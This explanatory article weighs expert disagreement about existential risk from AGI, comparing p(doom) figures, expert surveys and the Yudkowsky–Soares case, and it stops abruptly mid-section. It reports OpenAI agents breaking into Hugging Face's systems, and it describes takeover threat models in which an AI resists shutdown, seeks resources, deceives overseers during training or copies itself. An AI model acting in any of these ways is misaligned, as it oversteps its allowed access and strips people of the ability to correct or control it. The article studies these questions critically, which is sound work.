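# Expert disagreement about existential risk from AGI, and whether anyone knows enough to settle it

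## What is in dispute and what would count as knowing

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that AI able to do most human cognitive work will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Researchers had argued about it for years, but most people had not heard of it until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

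Other estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, gives a 99.9 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next century, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about that outcome. An earlier article, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, puts LeCun's estimate at less than 0.01 percent. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply concerned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists Hinton's estimate as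 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent.

A gap this wide is puzzling, because these people have read much the same research and some of them built the technology together. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how wide it is. The rule multiplies a person's old odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. LeCun's 0.01 percent is odds of 1 to 9,999, and Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent is odds of 999 to 1. Moving someone from LeCun's number to Yampolskiy's would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the world is headed for extinction than if it is not. No experiment or observation of that strength exists, so most of the gap must come from different starting assumptions, mistakes, and to some extent people using the same words for different things.

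### What the numbers are about

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but writers differ on how capable it must be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses "transformative AI" to mean machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. It treats this as somewhat harder to reach than AGI, which a few prominent people say has already arrived. So a probability "given AGI" may refer to something that exists now or something decades away.

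An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and allows an eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By that standard, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, but a world in which everyone lived comfortably under machines that nobody could ever overrule again might well be one.

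People in the field call a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe a p(doom). These figures circulate without the definitions behind them. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported the estimate of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, that AI takes over and many or most humans die. Grey and Segerie list Christiano at 46 percent. Both figures are right, but they cover different outcomes. In a breakdown published in spring 2023, Christiano gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then in one way or another. Two people who agreed with the whole breakdown could appear to disagree if one quoted 20 percent and the other quoted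 46.

Dates and conditions do the same damage. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, while a separate figure refers to extinction given that transformative AI arrives. If AI can cause extinction only once it is transformative, the two are linked by a simple product:

p(doom this century) = p(transformative AI this century) × p(doom this century, given that it arrives)

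Suppose two people both put the second factor at 40 percent. One thinks transformative AI is 90 percent likely this century and reports a risk of 36 percent, while the other thinks it is 25 percent likely and reports 10 percent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely the technology is to arrive this century. Public arguments often leave the time frame vague. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a well-known public debate, criticizes a speaker for ruling out dangerous AI for "the foreseeable future" without saying how many years that was. Even Yampolskiy's position has been presented with different time frames. The introduction in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* says AGI will "eventually" destroy civilization, while the 2026 report gives a time frame of a century.

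| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | Next century | IBTimes UK |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years from powerful AI | Grey and Segerie |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next ten years | Axios |
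| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | Not stated | TechRadar |

No choice of definitions will bring the top row and the bottom row together, though. There is a real disagreement underneath.

### Credence, hunch, justification, knowledge

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Anyone can have one about anything, even without evidence. A commuter who feels there is a 30 percent chance that an old road bridge will fail this winter has a credence. An informed hunch is better than a credence alone. It is a judgement by a well-informed person who cannot show that such judgements are reliable on this kind of question. A retired engineer who walks across the same bridge, dislikes the way the deck moves and also says 30 percent has an informed hunch. The engineer may be very good, but nobody recorded which bridges this engineer disliked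 and whether they failed.

An inspector who measures a bridge's corrosion, calculates how much load the steel can still bear, and concludes that the bridge is unsafe has a justified belief, because the evidence supports it. The belief could still be false if the gauge was faulty. To know that the bridge is unsafe, the inspector must also be right, and because of the measurements rather than by luck.

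Philosophers disagree about exactly where knowledge begins, but a public dispute needs a more practical standard. A workable one is that a claim counts as known when it has support that a competent doubter could inspect and should accept. A bridge inspector's measurements meet this standard, since a second engineer who thinks the bridge is fine can repeat them. A retired engineer's feeling that the bridge is unsafe does not, even if it is correct, because others cannot tell it from the feeling of an engineer who is wrong. The standard says "should accept" because some doubters will never accept anything, and their refusal should not prevent a claim from counting as known.

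The standard applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Putting the risk below one in ten thousand is a strong claim about technology that nobody has built, and a doubter can fairly ask how LeCun could tell that risk from one in a hundred. An insurer knows roughly what share of houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a person might know the probability of an AI catastrophe without knowing whether one will happen. They might also know only that the probability is above 1 percent, which might be all a government needs.

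Several of the best-known estimators describe their own figures as guesses. Hinton has said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes that remark beside his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent. LeCun calls any guess a wild one, then adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Christiano asked readers to treat his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and admitted to answering 33 percent on some days and 66 on others. It is harder to say how much weight a guess deserves when it comes from someone who knows this much about the subject.

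### A risk that people can calculate

LeCun has also called AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Asteroid impact passes the test fairly well. Small bodies hit the atmosphere often enough for instruments to count them, craters preserve a record of larger ones, and telescopes find new objects every night. Physics lets astronomers project a well-measured orbit decades ahead. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), by Carrie Nugent's team, simulated the orbits of five million objects more than 140 metres across over 150 years. It estimated about one impact every 11,000 years, or a little under a 1 percent chance per century. Techno-Science's *Your risk of dying from an asteroid vs a car accident* compares that rate with more familiar causes of death. An impact of this kind might devastate a region or might fall harmlessly in the sea.

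Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* explains that analysts estimate expected deaths by combining how often asteroids of each size strike, what share of that size astronomers already track, and how much harm a strike would do. In 2003, NASA used this method to project an average of about 150 deaths a year worldwide for 2008. Anyone who doubts the estimate can change one of the inputs and see how much the result changes.

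The method also works for single objects. In January 2025 astronomers gave the newly found asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Three orbit-computation centres in the United States and Europe verified the calculations independently, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. Within weeks, further observations had cut the chance to almost nothing.

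Researchers can estimate the risk from the largest asteroid impacts using smaller ones because the same well-tested physics governs both, even though no one has ever watched an asteroid cause a mass extinction. AI has small failures as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini reports that LeCun considers the incident "totally preventable" and blames badly designed containment, while others treat such cases as early versions of what they fear. No accepted law relates the number or severity of such incidents to the probability of extinction, so this one has not brought the two sides closer to agreement.

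### Kinds of uncertainty and ways of estimating

Some uncertainty comes from chance and some from missing knowledge. Before a coin toss, the chance of heads is 50 percent because the toss is random. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance is still 50 percent to everyone watching, but only because they can't see the coin, and lifting the hand removes the uncertainty. The 1.3 percent chance of impact given for the asteroid 2024 YR4 reflected almost entirely missing knowledge, because the asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements showed which.

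Estimates of AI risk mix chance with ignorance, which makes them easy to misread. Axios observed in September 2026 that people inside a laboratory may use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology, while to outsiders it sounds like the failure rate of an aircraft. The chance that a fair ten-sided die lands on seven stays at 10 percent however much anyone studies it, but a 10 percent estimate that reflects ignorance might move to 0.1 or 90 percent after a year of good research.

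There are also two broad ways to make an estimate. The inside view reasons about the details of the case. A couple planning a new kitchen might go through the job step by step and conclude that it will take six weeks. The outside view goes by the record of similar cases. The couple might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, hear four months, and expect the same.

The outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases to count. A motor insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old nurse could use the accident record of nurses or that of teenagers, and would get very different premiums. The possible reference classes for AGI differ even more. No new technology has ended humanity, but less capable species have often done badly when they encountered more capable ones. Neither set is obviously the right one, and the choice between them largely determines the estimate.

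### Why this question is so hard to evaluate

Several features of the question make it resist the usual methods, and they compound one another.

- The event has no precedent. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no established field has a record of predicting one, as the software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out. Grey and Segerie add that there is no standard method for calculating a p(doom) either.
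- The technology does not exist yet. The arrival dates for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collect run from 2027 to 2047, and the people who expect it do not agree on how it will work. Tests on current systems bear on it only if later systems resemble them.
- The outcome depends on what people do about it. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15 percent, but at about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to prevent it. A forecast of this kind is partly a forecast of laws, company decisions and treaties, which the forecast itself may influence. A warning that works will look afterwards like a false alarm.
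- Feedback comes late or never. A weather forecaster learns every morning how yesterday's forecast did. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036 and Yampolskiy's to about 2126, and survival until 2036 would hardly count against Hubinger, since "over 10 percent" leaves plenty of room for nothing to happen.
- Nobody can observe extinction afterwards. People will only ever look back on a history that humanity survived, whatever the odds were along the way, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same fact tilts the scorekeeping, because no one will be around to mark down those who said the risk was negligible if they turn out to be wrong.

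### Four views

People who have thought hard about these difficulties hold four different positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that reasoning alone can show that superintelligence would be deadly if anyone built it with present methods. They doubt that other experts' figures are close to reality, but they argue in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, that even a 5 percent risk would justify shutting down the field. Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians that "Nobody has a crystal ball", in testimony published on openparliament.ca, and he thinks this uncertainty is the reason policy should guard against the worst cases. LeCun and others judge the danger to be tiny, or too speculative to put ahead of existing problems. Gold is among the critics who think that no number is justified, high or low, and that stating one lends a guess the authority of a measurement.

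## What surveys of experts have found

Hinton, LeCun and Yampolskiy are well known for their opinions on AI risk, but they weren't chosen to represent anyone else. Asking a larger group the same question can show how common each opinion is. But the headline figures from surveys since 2023 range from 2 to 25 percent, mostly because researchers asked different people about different events.

### The latest figures

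The newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has answered regular questions about AI since mid-2025. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). More than half of them work on economics or policy, and the rest are computer scientists and people in the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the American public.

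In the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at its start die within five years, which would mean over 800 million deaths. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The corresponding figures were 1 and 5 percent for 2050, and 0.08 and 1 percent for 2030.

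In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. Each median, 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid, applies only if its scenario comes about, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted both medians and treated these as the only two possible scenarios would arrive at 6 percent if they thought them equally likely, or 8 percent if they thought rapid progress three times as likely as slow.

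The forecasters also explained their answers in writing. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, which is a judgement more about politics than technology. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

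Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher numbers for a much nearer date. The team, from the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants in 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants were given a list of 24 kinds of risk and considered only those they claimed to know about. They spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

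Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the worst level, "catastrophic". The highest average was 21.5 percent, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. That estimate fell to 12 percent when experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

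But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. For comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 alone, even if AI progress is slow. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had different harms in mind when they gave their numbers.

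The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), left out much of this detail and said the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". Readers could mistake this for a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, which nobody in the study estimated. Nor did anyone estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens, and adding up the separate figures would not give it because many of the risks overlap.

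People who work on existential risk gave the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

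The attendees had different outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and the chance of permanent disempowerment considerably higher, but added that a future without humans in charge might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive.

### A worry is not a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the findings above. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The team did not ask respondents how likely a disaster was. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

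Of the 3,718 respondents who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks.

Asking researchers to name their chief worry gives good evidence about what is on their minds, but it cannot show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thought mass unemployment 90 percent likely and human extinction 5 percent likely could sensibly name unemployment, even if they thought extinction would be far worse. That researcher would raise the median estimate of extinction risk in one survey, but in the other would be among the 97 percent who did not name extinction as their chief worry.

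The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Worries about alignment and control were a separate category with 4 percent, and there were smaller categories for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 percent, but the true share would be somewhat lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Even at 12 percent, a large majority would have a different main concern.

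### The AI Impacts surveys

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that had also surveyed the field in 2016 and 2022. In October 2023, the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent of those with a working address.

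All respondents estimated how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would be in the long run. Each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
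| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than those asked about extinction from AI of any kind. As a group, their answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely outcome. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both questions. The same thing happened in 2022, so it is probably not a fluke. Perhaps mentioning a way for things to go wrong makes the disaster easier to picture.

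The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Half of those who answered the general question about "future AI advances" said 5 percent or less, but the mean was 16 percent. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, and its choice would give readers quite different impressions of the field.

Opinions about the risk barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released between them. The median answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts had used before were the same in both years. Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Either most of them thought the danger had little to do with how soon such machines arrive, or they had not connected their answers about risk and timing.

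AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed those results as "coming soon" in June 2026. Its most recent published figures are therefore three years old and cannot show how researchers have responded to later developments in AI.

### Why the figures can all be right

The table below sets the main results side by side.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Period and condition | Result |
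|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts in computing, industry, economics and policy | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100, if progress is slow | Median 2% |
| Same panel | Same | Same | By 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Same panel | Same | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent, from dangerous capabilities | Within five years, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
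| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Leaders in work on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers | Existential risk is a person's chief worry | Not applicable | 3.4% of people |

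The estimates for 2030 look the most contradictory, but they define catastrophe differently. Risk specialists gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent, even with rapid progress. The panel's definition requires roughly 800 times as many deaths as the specialists' death threshold, and an event could meet the specialists' definition without killing anyone. The specialists' figure is also a mean, which a few high answers can raise without affecting the median.

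Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between surveys. The summit's attendees and the respondents to the AI Impacts survey were estimating the chance of nearly the same outcome. The attendees' estimate covered only the period up to a deadline, which should have made it lower, but their median was five times as high. The most obvious explanation is that the summit's attendees were a different group of people from the survey's respondents.

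### Who answers, and who does not

The summit's survey was bound to produce high estimates of the risk, because the attendees worked on AI safety and people who think AI will never threaten humanity rarely choose that career. The organisers acknowledged this when they published the results. One critic also complained that the invitations favoured one circle within the field, that attendees had been sent memos by its influential members to read in advance, and that the circle's opinions were then presented as those of AI safety leaders in general. The organisers replied that some attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any of the memos.

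The Delphi study has a milder form of the same problem. Its team could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited took part. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in.

AI Impacts tried hard to limit nonresponse to its survey, but 85 percent of the people it contacted did not take part. Half of those who answered gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5 percent. This establishes only that about 7.5 percent of everyone contacted holds that view. Whether it is typical of AI researchers depends on how closely the people who did not reply resemble those who did.

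AI Impacts argues that the researchers who replied closely resemble those it invited. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so researchers worried about AI had no special reason to accept. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few sceptics quit when extinction came up. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, so their lower response rate would have had little effect on the results. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have raised the overall figures.

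Researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5 percent. This is the survey's best evidence that committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the headline figure, since these researchers cannot have taken part out of an obsession with the subject. However, it also weakens the case for treating the figure as expert opinion, because it suggests that the researchers' training may have contributed very little to it. Severin Field has studied a related problem by surveying AI researchers on their familiarity with basic safety concepts.

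Some critics think that AI Impacts invited the wrong people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of venues used to choose invitees left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell had also ignored an invitation, and suspected that surveys like this attract junior researchers with fewer emails to answer.

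The University College London survey is at least as open to these doubts. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts points out that the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4 percent of those invited. The London team didn't pay participants and says it expects some self-selection by people who find such questions interesting.

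### How wording changes the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required people to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything will one day exist. The question about the long-run effects of such machines requires that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption cannot explain the 5 percent.

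Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because the questions mentioned human extinction without describing how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that the public ought to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about extinction, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that half of its respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up.

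Other critics noted that AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. The group replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders, and that it has spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Its best defence is that it published the wording of every question and every result, including those that make the researchers look inconsistent.

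Some of the inconsistencies are large. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, they gave 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project. Members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent when they answered in percentages. A similar group, who saw examples of rare events such as being killed by lightning and answered in odds, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

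If researchers behave in the same way, their 5 percent might reflect a vague sense that the risk is small but worth mentioning. AI Impacts doubts this, arguing that anyone with a tiny number in mind would have typed 0 or 1, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have not. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows what AI researchers would say if they had to answer in odds.

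When the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's first results in November 2025, it announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers objected that the figure was a forecast of how the panel would vote, not the probability of rapid progress.

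The two can differ considerably. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it comes, the panelist expects 90 percent of colleagues to recognise it. If it doesn't, they expect 10 percent to pick it anyway. The expected share of the vote is then:

(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.18, or 18 percent

This is nearly double the panelist's real estimate. The institute corrected its report within weeks, and the mistake does not affect the 2026 risk figures, which come from direct questions about likelihood. Because the 23 percent is a share of votes rather than a probability, it cannot be combined with the later medians to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe this century. Treating it as the chance of rapid progress, and assigning the rest to slow progress, would give a risk of about 4 percent, which no expert stated.

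The scenarios also cause some difficulty. One reader complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious enough to come close to AGI, while some panelists thought that scenario had already happened. People who read it so differently were not all imagining the same future when they estimated the risk in a slow world.

### What a median of opinions can establish

Surveys are good evidence of what people believe. AI Impacts' results disprove the claim, which it says it has often heard, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Even if every researcher who did not respond to the survey thinks the risk is zero, more than a thousand published AI researchers put it at 5 percent or more.

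The survey doesn't establish whether the respondents are right. Dietterich doubts that most of them analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts itself says that the survey takes about 15 minutes, during which people also estimate when AI will master various tasks and jobs. AI Impacts calls the results rough estimates and defends them by arguing that governments have to act on somebody's guess. This is fair, but it makes the survey a reason to investigate the danger, not a measurement of it.

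Averaging many guesses can produce a good estimate when people make different mistakes. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, everyone can see the ox, and the guesses that are too high largely cancel out those that are too low. Nobody has seen the AI systems that might threaten humanity, and researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may well make the same mistakes. If they all lean too far in one direction, surveying ten times as many of them would make the average more precise without correcting the error.

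A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. It would be 5 percent if everyone said 5 percent, but also if one person said 5 percent, half of the rest said zero and the other half said 50. A government using the AI Impacts survey to make decisions should use the mean, which was 16 percent on the general question, if it thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the high estimates might be correct. If it can tell which respondents judge such things well, it should use their estimates instead.

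A percentage alone gives a doubter nothing to check, so it does not amount to knowledge. The Delphi study and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected written reasons, which are more useful because a doubter can examine them. For example, one can ask whether past disasters led governments to impose strict rules in time to prevent bigger ones, and the answer would matter even if only one forecaster had thought of the argument.

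## The view that the danger can be known by reasoning

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the boldest argument about AI risk that a doubter can examine. Yudkowsky is the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). They try to show that people can predict by reasoning alone what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking.

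Their prediction applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the book's central sentence, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes. Governments might ban the technology, or researchers might find much better methods first. Someone who accepted the whole argument could therefore still have a low p(doom) if they expected a worldwide ban.

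Yudkowsky avoids giving a number even for the conditional claim. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI researcher Max Harms guesses that the number would be about 99 percent, but says that Yudkowsky's estimates have been very unstable and that Yudkowsky does not know how to calibrate them. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky suggests that people instead tell each other the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

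### The argument

The case has four main premises.

1. Training does not give developers precise control over what an AI ends up wanting. "Wanting" needs no feelings here: a chess program wants to win in the sense that its moves steer towards winning. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.
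2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to make paperclips could both do more with extra computers, and neither could do anything after someone switched it off. This is instrumental convergence: very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.
3. A far more capable system would prevail over humanity, because it would find strategies that people had not thought of and could not counter.
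4. There may be no second attempt. If the first system able to defeat humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.

On this view, AIs could kill humans without malice. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that AIs would use the world's resources for their own ends, and humans would die as a side effect.

People often reply that an AI might value something humans provide, such as art. Elon Musk's company xAI hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people around because they are interesting. In the online supplement *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of an AI that cares about symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but a system maximizing symmetry could get it more efficiently from almost anything else.

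They also deny that partial success would bring a partly good future. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily "95 percent nice", since it could have many reasons for behaving well during training. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect that particular outcome. They think it is possible to instil good goals, but that the target is too small to hit in a hurry with present methods.

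### Predicting the end without the path

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some predictions do not need one. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they point out that anyone can predict you will not win the lottery without knowing which numbers you will pick or which will come up. Similarly, an ice cube dropped in hot water will certainly have melted ten minutes later, even though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be.

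*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a supplement, gives another example from chess. To predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program, a person would have to play at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will beat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares call predictions of this sort "easy calls." Adler explains in a review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that easy calls concern the state a system will settle into, whatever route it takes. Hard calls concern the route, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know. They do not say whether superintelligence will require a new kind of AI, or how it would outwit people. Their book describes one way humanity could go extinct, but in *Resources for Part II* they say this story isn't a prediction, because every added detail makes a story less likely. They are confident that most of the other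 possible stories also end in extinction.

People can sometimes know an outcome by reasoning, without having seen it before. Someone who understood heat but had never seen ice in hot water could correctly predict at the first attempt that it would melt. They would need no track record because they could derive the answer from the theory.

But we can be certain of the outcomes in these examples because physicists have tested the laws of heat exhaustively, anyone can calculate a lottery's odds, and Stockfish has won a vast number of games. Not every unpredictable path has a predictable end. A marble dropped into a bowl will finish at the bottom however it bounces, but one dropped on a sharp ridge may finish on either side. Before making an easy call about superintelligence, one has to know that the future is like the bowl, and only the premises can establish that.

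The argument about goals most resembles a lottery, because most conceivable goals leave no room for flourishing people, just as most tickets lose. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, while developers train an AI towards behaviour they like, so counting the bad goals does not give the odds of ending up with one. The argument also needs the claim that training shapes what an AI does much more reliably than what it wants.

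The chess example assumes that both players start with equal pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated having a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game, then asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up for titotal to win. With only a king, Stockfish would obviously lose. Whether a superintelligence would start with enough resources to win is likewise a separate question from how skillfully it would use them.

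### What anyone can check today

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could count against the book's case. This objection goes too far, because people can test some of the premises, at least in part.

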